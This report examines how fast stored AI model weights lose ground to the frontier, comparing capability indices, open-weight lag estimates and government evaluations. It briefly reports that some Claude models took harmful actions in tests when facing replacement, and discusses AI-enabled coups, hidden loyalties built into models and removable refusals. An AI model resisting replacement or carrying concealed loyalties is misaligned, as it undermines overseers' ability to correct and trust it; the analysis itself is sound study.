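# How fast preserved AI model weights fall behind the frontier

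## What a preserved copy is and why its value changes

A preserved copy of an AI model is a stored set of its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The developer no longer updates this copy. Researchers keep such copies to study old models, and businesses keep them so that a supplier cannot take away a working system. A more speculative, political reason is that a copy kept abroad or in escrow could serve as a reserve against a government that has used AI to make itself impossible to remove from power. Because developers keep building better models while the copy stays the same, a copy that matched the world's best model when it was stored will probably be behind the best model a year later.

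The holder is whoever keeps the copy and might run or modify it. The leader is the developer that has the most capable models and keeps improving them, or the state that controls that developer. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier includes only models that their developers have released.

### Weights and what it takes to run them

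A large language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts the incoming text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the multipliers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training sets the weights and ordinary use does not change them, so a preserved copy can still do after five years whatever it could do when it was saved.

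Model weights are stored as files. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative with an armed escort took the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to *The classified frontier* (2026). The files had to be carried in because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection. Weights hold most of what a developer has paid for. RAND, the American research institute, describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and warns that an attacker who takes them gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

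Storing a model is far easier than running it. Its size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. But for the model to answer at a useful speed, the whole terabyte has to be in the fast memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of such memory, so eight H200s have barely enough to load the model. Serving many users or processing long documents requires more.

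The holder also needs serving software, which loads the weights, divides the calculation among the chips and queues the requests. This software has to match the model's architecture, meaning the exact order and shape of the calculation. A developer that keeps its weights private usually keeps the architecture private too, so someone holding only the weights would have to reconstruct it. For the model to run commands, search files and work for hours, the holder also needs agent software, often called a harness or scaffolding. Somebody has to know how to operate all of this. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, criticises the fixation on closed models for drawing attention away from human capacity, scaffolding and access to infrastructure.

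Once the equipment is in place, running a single job can be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models in simulated cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, and a holder using its own machines would have different costs.

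### Where a model's ability comes from

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the developer adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training is everything after that: training on worked examples, training on human ratings of answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

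Users can get more out of finished weights by using more computation at run time. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, or makes several attempts, solves problems it fails in one quick reply. But this has limits. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

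Algorithmic efficiency and distillation also matter to anyone left with an old copy. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability with the methods of a given date. As methods improve, other developers can match the copy with less computation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a weaker developer gain some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it.

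### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access through an interface that it controls.

The difference determines who can withdraw the model. AISI points out that with open weights, users can host the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and depend on a base that no provider can change or retire. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, accepts much of this. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the computation to run it. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published goes further, presenting such models as a way to give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on".

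Users of closed models lack that control, because companies can change their products and governments can restrict access to them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model has since come back, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as active. But for a time the government decided who could use it, and customers without the weights had no recourse.

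After an open release, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban an account or recall the model, and anyone with the weights, including someone who intends to misuse them, can train its refusals away. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander concludes that nobody can permanently secure such a model against misuse or loss of control, since it lies outside central control by design. Someone who obtains a closed model's weights is likewise free of the developer's restrictions and safeguards.

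A preserved copy can come from an open-weight model or a closed one. Open-weight models are easier to preserve because copies already exist in many countries and no authority can recall them all. However, they start an average of four months behind the frontier, according to *Open-weight models*, an overview page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A copy of a closed model can start at the frontier, but few people are in a position to make one.

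### The idea of a reserve

The political case for keeping a copy rests on a worry about what one group could do if it alone had capable AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work remove this check. They name three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's head instead of its rules, hidden loyalties that someone builds into a system that looks neutral, and exclusive access by a small group to the strongest capabilities.

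Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had earlier argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that such a hold on power could last for millions of years, provided that AI could do everything human workers can and the institution in power could defend itself against outside threats. Human regimes change because rulers die, successors want different things and subordinates drift from their instructions. An institution staffed by AI systems could keep the same aims by storing its goals digitally, correcting copying errors and restoring its staff from backups.

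A reader can take the shorter-term version seriously without accepting the millions of years, and people who disagree about which government to fear do. Amodei worries most about authoritarian states using superior AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own populations. Leicht thinks the state's growing control over frontier AI in the name of national security is inevitable, but warns in *Locked Down* that blind trust in it leads towards "dangerous and self-entrenching power concentration".

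A reserve copy is meant to guard against one party having exclusive access to capable AI. If a regime's hold on power depends on such a monopoly, a copy it cannot reach ends the monopoly. People outside the regime's control could use the copy to search its software for weaknesses, protect their own communications, or do planning and analysis that would otherwise take a staff they do not have. They would not need permission from the developer, which the regime might control by then.

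There are three objections to keeping a reserve copy of a model. The copy reproduces the model's faults, including any hidden loyalty somebody has built into it. The holder is also a risk, since a group that opens the reserve gets a powerful system with nobody watching, and may have ambitions of its own. Those two objections don't get worse with time, but the third does, because the regime keeps its laboratories and goes on improving its models while the opposition has only what somebody saved before the takeover. A reserve that stays useful for ten years could matter a great deal, but one that stays useful for six months matters only to people who act almost at once.

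### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, already preserves its models, though not as a reserve against a regime. Under its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* of November 2025, the company keeps the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models that it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. It gives four reasons. Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse; some users value particular models; researchers want to compare old models with new ones; and, "most speculatively", the models may have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement.

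Anthropic has since changed the terms in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its models to have. The document makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and adds that the company will try to find a way to preserve them even if Anthropic ceases to exist. This partly answers an objection from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the original promise made the models' survival depend on the company's. He proposed that Anthropic arrange for others to take over, and a promise to try still falls well short of that. As of December 2026, Anthropic continues to affirm the long-term preservation of weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

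For the political purpose, the exception matters most, because the government that a reserve should check could also require that the weights be deleted. Weights that exist only on the leader's own premises are therefore a poor reserve.

Under the same policy, a preserved model is not necessarily available to use. Anthropic calls preservation a small and low-cost step, but it still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Requests to a retired model fail. The company made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 and still offers to paying subscribers, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company to doing the same for other models.

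Retirement dates give a crude first indication of how quickly a model falls behind. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each left service 12 to 14 months after the date in the model's identifier, while Opus 3 lasted 22 months. These figures do not measure the useful life of a copy, because Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. Opus 4 could do everything on its last day in service that it could do on its first, but the available alternatives had improved.

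### The question

That contrast can be put exactly. Let *C* be the ability of the copy on the day of storage, *H*(*t*) whatever the holder has added to it by time *t*, and *F*(*t*) the ability of the frontier at that time, all on one scale. The capability gap is then

*F*(*t*) − [*C* + *H*(*t*)].

*C* is nearly constant, but the copy's training data end on a fixed date, so its information about current events or the latest version of some software goes stale even where its skill does not. *F*(*t*) rises, and the gap widens whenever the frontier improves faster than the holder can improve the copy. The question is how fast the gap widens and how wide it can become before the copy is no longer useful for a given purpose. Damage to the files or a shortage of chips could end the copy's usefulness much sooner, but here the copy is assumed to be intact and the holder to have a fixed amount of computing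 power.

The most obvious influence is the frontier's pace, which may change, particularly if the leader hands its research over to its own models. The holder can counter the frontier's advance by raising *H*(*t*) through further post-training, more computation at run time, better agent software and, if it can get access to a newer model, distillation from that model.

The copy's purpose matters at least as much. Some tasks involve an opponent, such as breaking into a network that a newer model defends, and an unchanged copy gets worse at these as the opponent's model improves. The relevant gap is between the copy and the opponent's model, which may not be at the frontier. A police force, for example, may still be using last year's model. Other tasks, such as translating a legal code, have a fixed standard, so a copy that does them well today will continue to do so regardless of what models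 others have.

A preserved copy's value also depends on what the leading developer discloses. Published methods give the holder improvements without having to develop them, and released models give it something to distil from and compare the copy with. The leader can stop publishing methods and releasing models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. If a developer goes on improving its models during such a pause, the true frontier moves ahead of the public one, and a holder who can see only released models will think the copy is closer to the frontier than it is.

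## Age, time lag and capability gap

Different ways of measuring how far a preserved copy has fallen behind can give very different results for the same model. Age is the simplest measure and the least informative. Someone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B today gets a new copy of a very old model, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024.

Three measures are more useful than age. Lag at release is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and the release of an open-weight model at that level. Running lag is the time since the frontier was at the same level as a particular fixed model. The capability gap is the difference in ability between a model and the frontier, measured on some scale.

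### Lag at release and running lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated both lags on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Raschka counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed and the model had not changed.

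Suppose that the frontier first reached a model's level on date *τ* and that the model came out on date *r*. On any later date *t*, the running lag is

*t* − *τ* = (*r* − *τ*) + (*t* − *r*).

Here *r* − *τ* is the lag at release, which is fixed, and *t* − *r* is the model's age. A closed model that sets a new record has no lag at release, so the running lag of a copy equals the model's age.

The lag at release has shown no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) 130 days, Kimi K3 (summer 2026) 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Someone who always switches to the best new open-weight model therefore stays a few months behind. But by the same method, someone who kept Llama 3.1 405B was 934 days behind by 3 December 2026, and someone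 who kept DeepSeek-R1 was 812 days behind.

The common claim that open models are a few months behind the frontier applies to a copy only on the day somebody stores it. Even then, the gap may be larger, since, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### A common scale of ability

Measuring the capability gap requires a scale that covers both the preserved copy and the frontier. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a score, rarely does, because new models soon get nearly everything right and old models get nearly everything wrong on the harder benchmarks that replace it. Researchers have adopted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together, even if the students took different tests.

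The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses the simplest version in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The probability *p* that a model solves a task is

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

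The formula is easier to read in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging it gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = e^(*θ* − *δ*),

so adding a fixed amount to *θ* multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI stretches the scale so that 200 points triple the odds. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time.

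Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and relied on overlaps to fill the holes. If an old model and a middling one both took benchmark A, and the middling one and a new one both took benchmark B, the middling model connects the other two. Their formula is

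expected score = σ(*α*[*C* − *D*]),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. They admit that no single number really captures what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated scale of this kind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for a model to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power figures, so any steady rise in scores over the years isn't built into the method.

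The predictions depend on ability (*C*) and difficulty (*D*) only through the difference between them. Adding 1,000 to every ability and difficulty would therefore leave the fit unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so 20 points is the gap between two models released just under 14 months apart.

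### Five models after their release

GPT-5 is the easiest model to follow because its score is 150 by definition. It led the index in August 2025. According to scores Epoch AI calculated from its data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was 5 points ahead by December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro nearly 12 points ahead by April 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* then reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in mid-September 2026. GPT-5 had therefore fallen 16 points behind in about 13 months, or 14 to 15 points a year. Epoch AI finds a close rate, 14 points a year, for the whole period since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

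The table covers GPT-5 and four other models, using the scores of 1 September 2026. The last three columns show how many points each model was behind the best released model at the end of August each year. The best scores on those dates were 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 150.0 (GPT-5) and 162.5 (Claude Fable 5).

| Model | Released | ECI | Gap, Aug 2024 | Gap, Aug 2025 | Gap, Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
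| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.8 | 23.8 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | January 2025 | 139.7 | – | 10.3 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150.0 | – | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July 2026 | 157.3 | – | – | 5.2 |

Over any given period, every fixed model falls behind the frontier by the same number of points, because only the frontier moves. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B each fell 20 points further behind in the year to August 2025. In the following year, both models, along with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, fell 12.5 points further behind. The choice of model affects where a copy starts but not how fast it falls behind. A holder who had stored Claude Fable 5 instead of Kimi K3 would have started about 5 points closer to the frontier, equivalent to between four and five months at 14 points a year.

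The capability gap grows in steps, while running lag grows smoothly. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind when it came out in mid-July 2026 and still 5.2 points behind six weeks later, because no released model had yet beaten Claude Fable 5. Some of the difference between the two yearly losses has the same cause, since GPT-5 came out just before the end of August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra came out just after the end of August 2026.

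A longer pause followed GPT-4. When Claude 3 Opus took the lead at the end of February 2024, GPT-4 was almost a year old, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher. The uncertainty in both scores is several points, so a copy of GPT-4 had not fallen measurably behind in its first year. A copy of GPT-5 fell 5 points behind in its first four months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year before reasoning models, so the capability gap after a year of lag has varied widely over time.

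When the frontier plateaus, the lag also depends on how it is counted. Raschka counts from the day a closed model first reached a given level. By that rule, an open-weight model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have been almost a year behind on the day before Claude 3 Opus came out, even though no closed model was better. Epoch AI counts from the last day the best model was not significantly better, so the lag in the same case would be zero.

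The measured lag also depends on how strictly a match is defined. For its four-month average in early 2026, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations used to test the uncertainty. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher would have raised the average to six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year. The longer figures are better for planning how long a preserved copy will stay useful, because a model with a 5% chance of being as good as another is probably worse.

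Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index, even though the models stay the same. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in the version used in May 2026 and 161.7 by September, while the scores of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 hardly moved. The refitting therefore widened the gap between each of these three models and GPT-5.5 Pro by about two months' worth of progress. Anyone who compares a score from an old version with one from a new version will mistake such a revision for progress.

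### From months to lengths of task

A gap in points means little to someone deciding what work to give a copy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best models' time horizon has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every *D* months, a model that is *L* months behind the frontier has missed *L*/*D* doublings, and the frontier's time horizon is

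2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long as the model's own.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits an exponential trend to METR's data and finds that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, while open models lag by an average of 4.4 months. At that rate, closed models have a time horizon 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as that of open models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so a model 4.4 months behind it would have one of about 7 hours.

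For a fixed copy, *L* keeps growing. With the same doubling time, the ratio is about 4.5 after 12 months and about 21 after 24 months. If the frontier time horizon were 12 hours, a copy two years behind would complete half of the tasks that take a person about 35 minutes. Mozilla also finds that open models' time horizons double faster, every 3.9 months. People who keep downloading new open models benefit from this, but the fixed copy's time horizon stays the same.

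These figures are rough, and small errors in *D* produce large errors in the ratio. Ho and colleagues estimated how general ability relates to time horizon by fitting a line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checking it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. At the frontier's pace in late 2025, their line implies that the time horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months. Over two years, that growth gives a ratio of about 58, nearly three times the figure from Mozilla's doubling time. If the frontier accelerates, *D* falls and the ratio grows faster.

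A time horizon is also not a sharp boundary. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so the model fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. Mozilla's summary of its comparison, that either model can handle tasks under eight hours and neither can handle those over twelve, simplifies this. As tasks get longer, an old copy's success rate falls gradually, so a holder who can check the results and try again may still get some use out of it on long tasks.

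### Looking back and looking forward

Running lag is the age of the frontier that a copy matches, which can be worked out from records of released models. Nobody can know when others will match today's frontier until it happens. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison on 3 December 2026 with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody knows when the first open-weight model will reach that score.

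If open-weight models always trailed closed models by the same amount of time, the time since a closed model first reached their current level would equal the time they need to reach the current frontier. In practice the two can differ widely. When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with 150 points in Epoch AI's scores, one of the best open-weight models was a two-week-old version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 144.8 points. A closed model had first passed that level in mid-April, less than four months earlier. With the same lag, open-weight models would have reached GPT-5's level by early December. Kimi K2.6 reached it in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5, with a score of 151.0.

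Someone deciding whether to store a closed model may care more about how soon a comparable model will be freely available. A copy of GPT-5 made on its first day would have given its holder something nobody else outside OpenAI had. By April 2026, anyone could download a model of about the same general ability. The copy would still have worked as well as ever and been well ahead of most older models, but its abilities would no longer have been scarce. A group that risks a great deal to obtain a frontier model may therefore gain only a few months' lead over what it could later download for free, if other developers keep releasing open weights.

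### Why index points are not units of usefulness

The ECI has no natural zero, so a model with 166 points is not 11% better than one with 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and even those have no fixed practical value. Epoch AI intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When it launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would mean tasks about nine times as long.

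The same gain in points raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI rates WeirdML and ARC-AGI as equally difficult, but they have different slopes. A rise from 145 to 150 points lifts the expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. On a much easier benchmark, the same rise would barely change the score, because both models would already be close to 100%. CAISI's test results show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of its 285 difficult hacking challenges and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, they scored 96% and 90%. The 460-point gap between the two models would therefore matter much more to a holder who wanted to break into computers than to one who wanted a scientific reference tool.

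Models also have different strengths, which a single score doesn't show. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but on software engineering alone Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A preserved copy of Claude Fable 5.1 would have been behind the frontier in general but at least level with GPT-6 Astra for programming. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A holder with one purpose in mind should therefore compare models on tasks that resemble it, even if the results are fewer and noisier.

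Developers can also train their models for well-known benchmarks, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than developers of closed ones. If so, the starting scores of Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 are somewhat too high, and a preserved copy of any of them is further behind in ordinary work than the table shows.

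## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates made in 2026 put open-weight models between about two and ten months behind closed ones. The estimates vary partly because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in some skills than in others, and partly because researchers chose different tests and converted scores into months in different ways. Depending on the lag, a free download could match a stored copy of a closed model within about two months, or the copy could stay scarce for most of a year.

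### Epoch AI's average of four months

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date when the best available model was not significantly better than it. The lag is the time since that date. It grows by a day each day and drops when a better open model comes out, so the average includes the wait between releases. Raschka's lags at release exclude that wait, which is one reason some of them are shorter.

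Epoch AI used a method called the bootstrap to decide what counts as significantly better. The method draws scores at random from the full set of benchmark results, with replacement, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the whole index to this sample and repeats the process many times. If a model leads only because of one or two lucky results, its lead disappears in many of the refits. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits.

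In the May data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, with a range of 155.8 to 167.5. The overlap between these ranges does not mean the models could easily be equal, because a refit that stretches the scale moves both scores together. Epoch AI removes this shared error by comparing the two models within each refit.

The stricter rule, which compares central estimates, gave an average lag of six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a lower score than the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By this rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day and more than six months behind by the end of May.

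The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI likens this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same data can support a lag of four months, six months or more than eight, depending on how one converts points into time.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). It plotted the open and closed frontiers over time and measured the horizontal distance between them at each level of ability. The average capability gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For a while in 2024 there was no gap, because Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind,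 because it is small compared with these intervals and the two analyses used different methods.

Both analyses could include only models with enough benchmark results. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been out for a month by late May and still had no ECI score. The lag looks longer when a strong open model is missing and shorter when a strong closed one is. Epoch AI thinks its May estimate may be too low, partly because leading developers do not always release their best models.

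### Public and private tests

Epoch AI's other reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't easily train for because the evaluator keeps the questions secret.

Ihle (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The gap was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. For most benchmarks, Ihle set thresholds five percentage points apart and recorded when a closed model and then an open model first crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. The study has about 110 such data points. On both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

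The trend is more believable because two separate sets of tests agree on it. The estimate of eight to ten months is less certain. Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI puzzles when evaluators sent them through the companies' interfaces. Either kind of access would help closed models and so exaggerate the gap. The private group also contains all three tests that Ihle classes as reasoning, and open models may be weaker at reasoning whether or not the questions are secret.

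CAISI's test results for individual models help distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows the percentage of each test that each model got right. The figures for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
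| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |

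On the mathematics and science tests, the two open models are level with Claude Opus 4.6 or slightly better, but on PortBench they are 16 to 18 points behind it. That result casts doubt on Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are both newer than Opus 4.6. PortBench's secrecy can't fully explain the gap, because the open models also trail on the hacking challenges, which are public. DeepSeek's own report leaves out all three of the tests on which V4 Pro does worst. If a developer works towards certain tests, its models will probably do less well on others, even if the questions are public.

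Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, takes a similar view. It presumes that the leading Chinese open developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American ones, because they want to appear close behind. It also calls the Chinese models "genuinely strong" and rejects the idea that overfitting explains their success.

### The dispute over CAISI's eight months

In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier because it performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's published results, as CAISI reads them, would put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's fit, V4 Pro is 199 points below Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of success on any given task.

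DeepSeek's technical paper says that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 ...", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The lowest estimate, 2.2 months, comes from the tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed average of benchmark scores. This is the shortest lag the tracker has recorded.

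The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects to CAISI's result on the grounds that CAISI is part of the US government and probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. CAISI's report already addresses some of these objections. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad, and it included two tests that it considers uncontaminated. It also ran the weights on machines it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond score to rule out errors in the setup.

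These are good answers to a charge of manipulation, but they don't settle which tests should count. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For a reader who mostly wants mathematics, V4 Pro is nearly level with the best American models. Reproducing a score on short science questions also doesn't show that the setup was right for long tasks in which the model uses tools. CAISI capped the computation on those tasks, and it notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices.

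There are also statistical doubts about CAISI's estimates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that statisticians developed the standard tools of item response theory for human exams. AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may bunch together. CAISI's fit covers 35 models and assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI says it chose this version of the theory because it is simple and predicts results well, and it has promised a fuller account. Its margins of error, such as 28 points either way for DeepSeek V4 Pro, wouldn't reveal a mistake in that assumption or in the choice of tests.

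CAISI and Epoch AI broadly agree about how good open models were in the spring of 2026. CAISI put V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best model. At the same time, Epoch AI put Kimi K2.6, the best open model it could score, less than two points above GPT-5. Their estimates of the lag in months differ because Epoch AI resolves uncertainty in the open model's favour in each comparison and CAISI does not.

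CAISI's next result also showed a shorter lag, down two months because of a single new release. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### Hacking, long tasks and other skills

Cyberattack skills have had the most attention because governments want to know how long defenders have before dangerous abilities become freely available. In July 2026, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones.

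The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Their four levels of difficulty range from work for a technically minded beginner to problems that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

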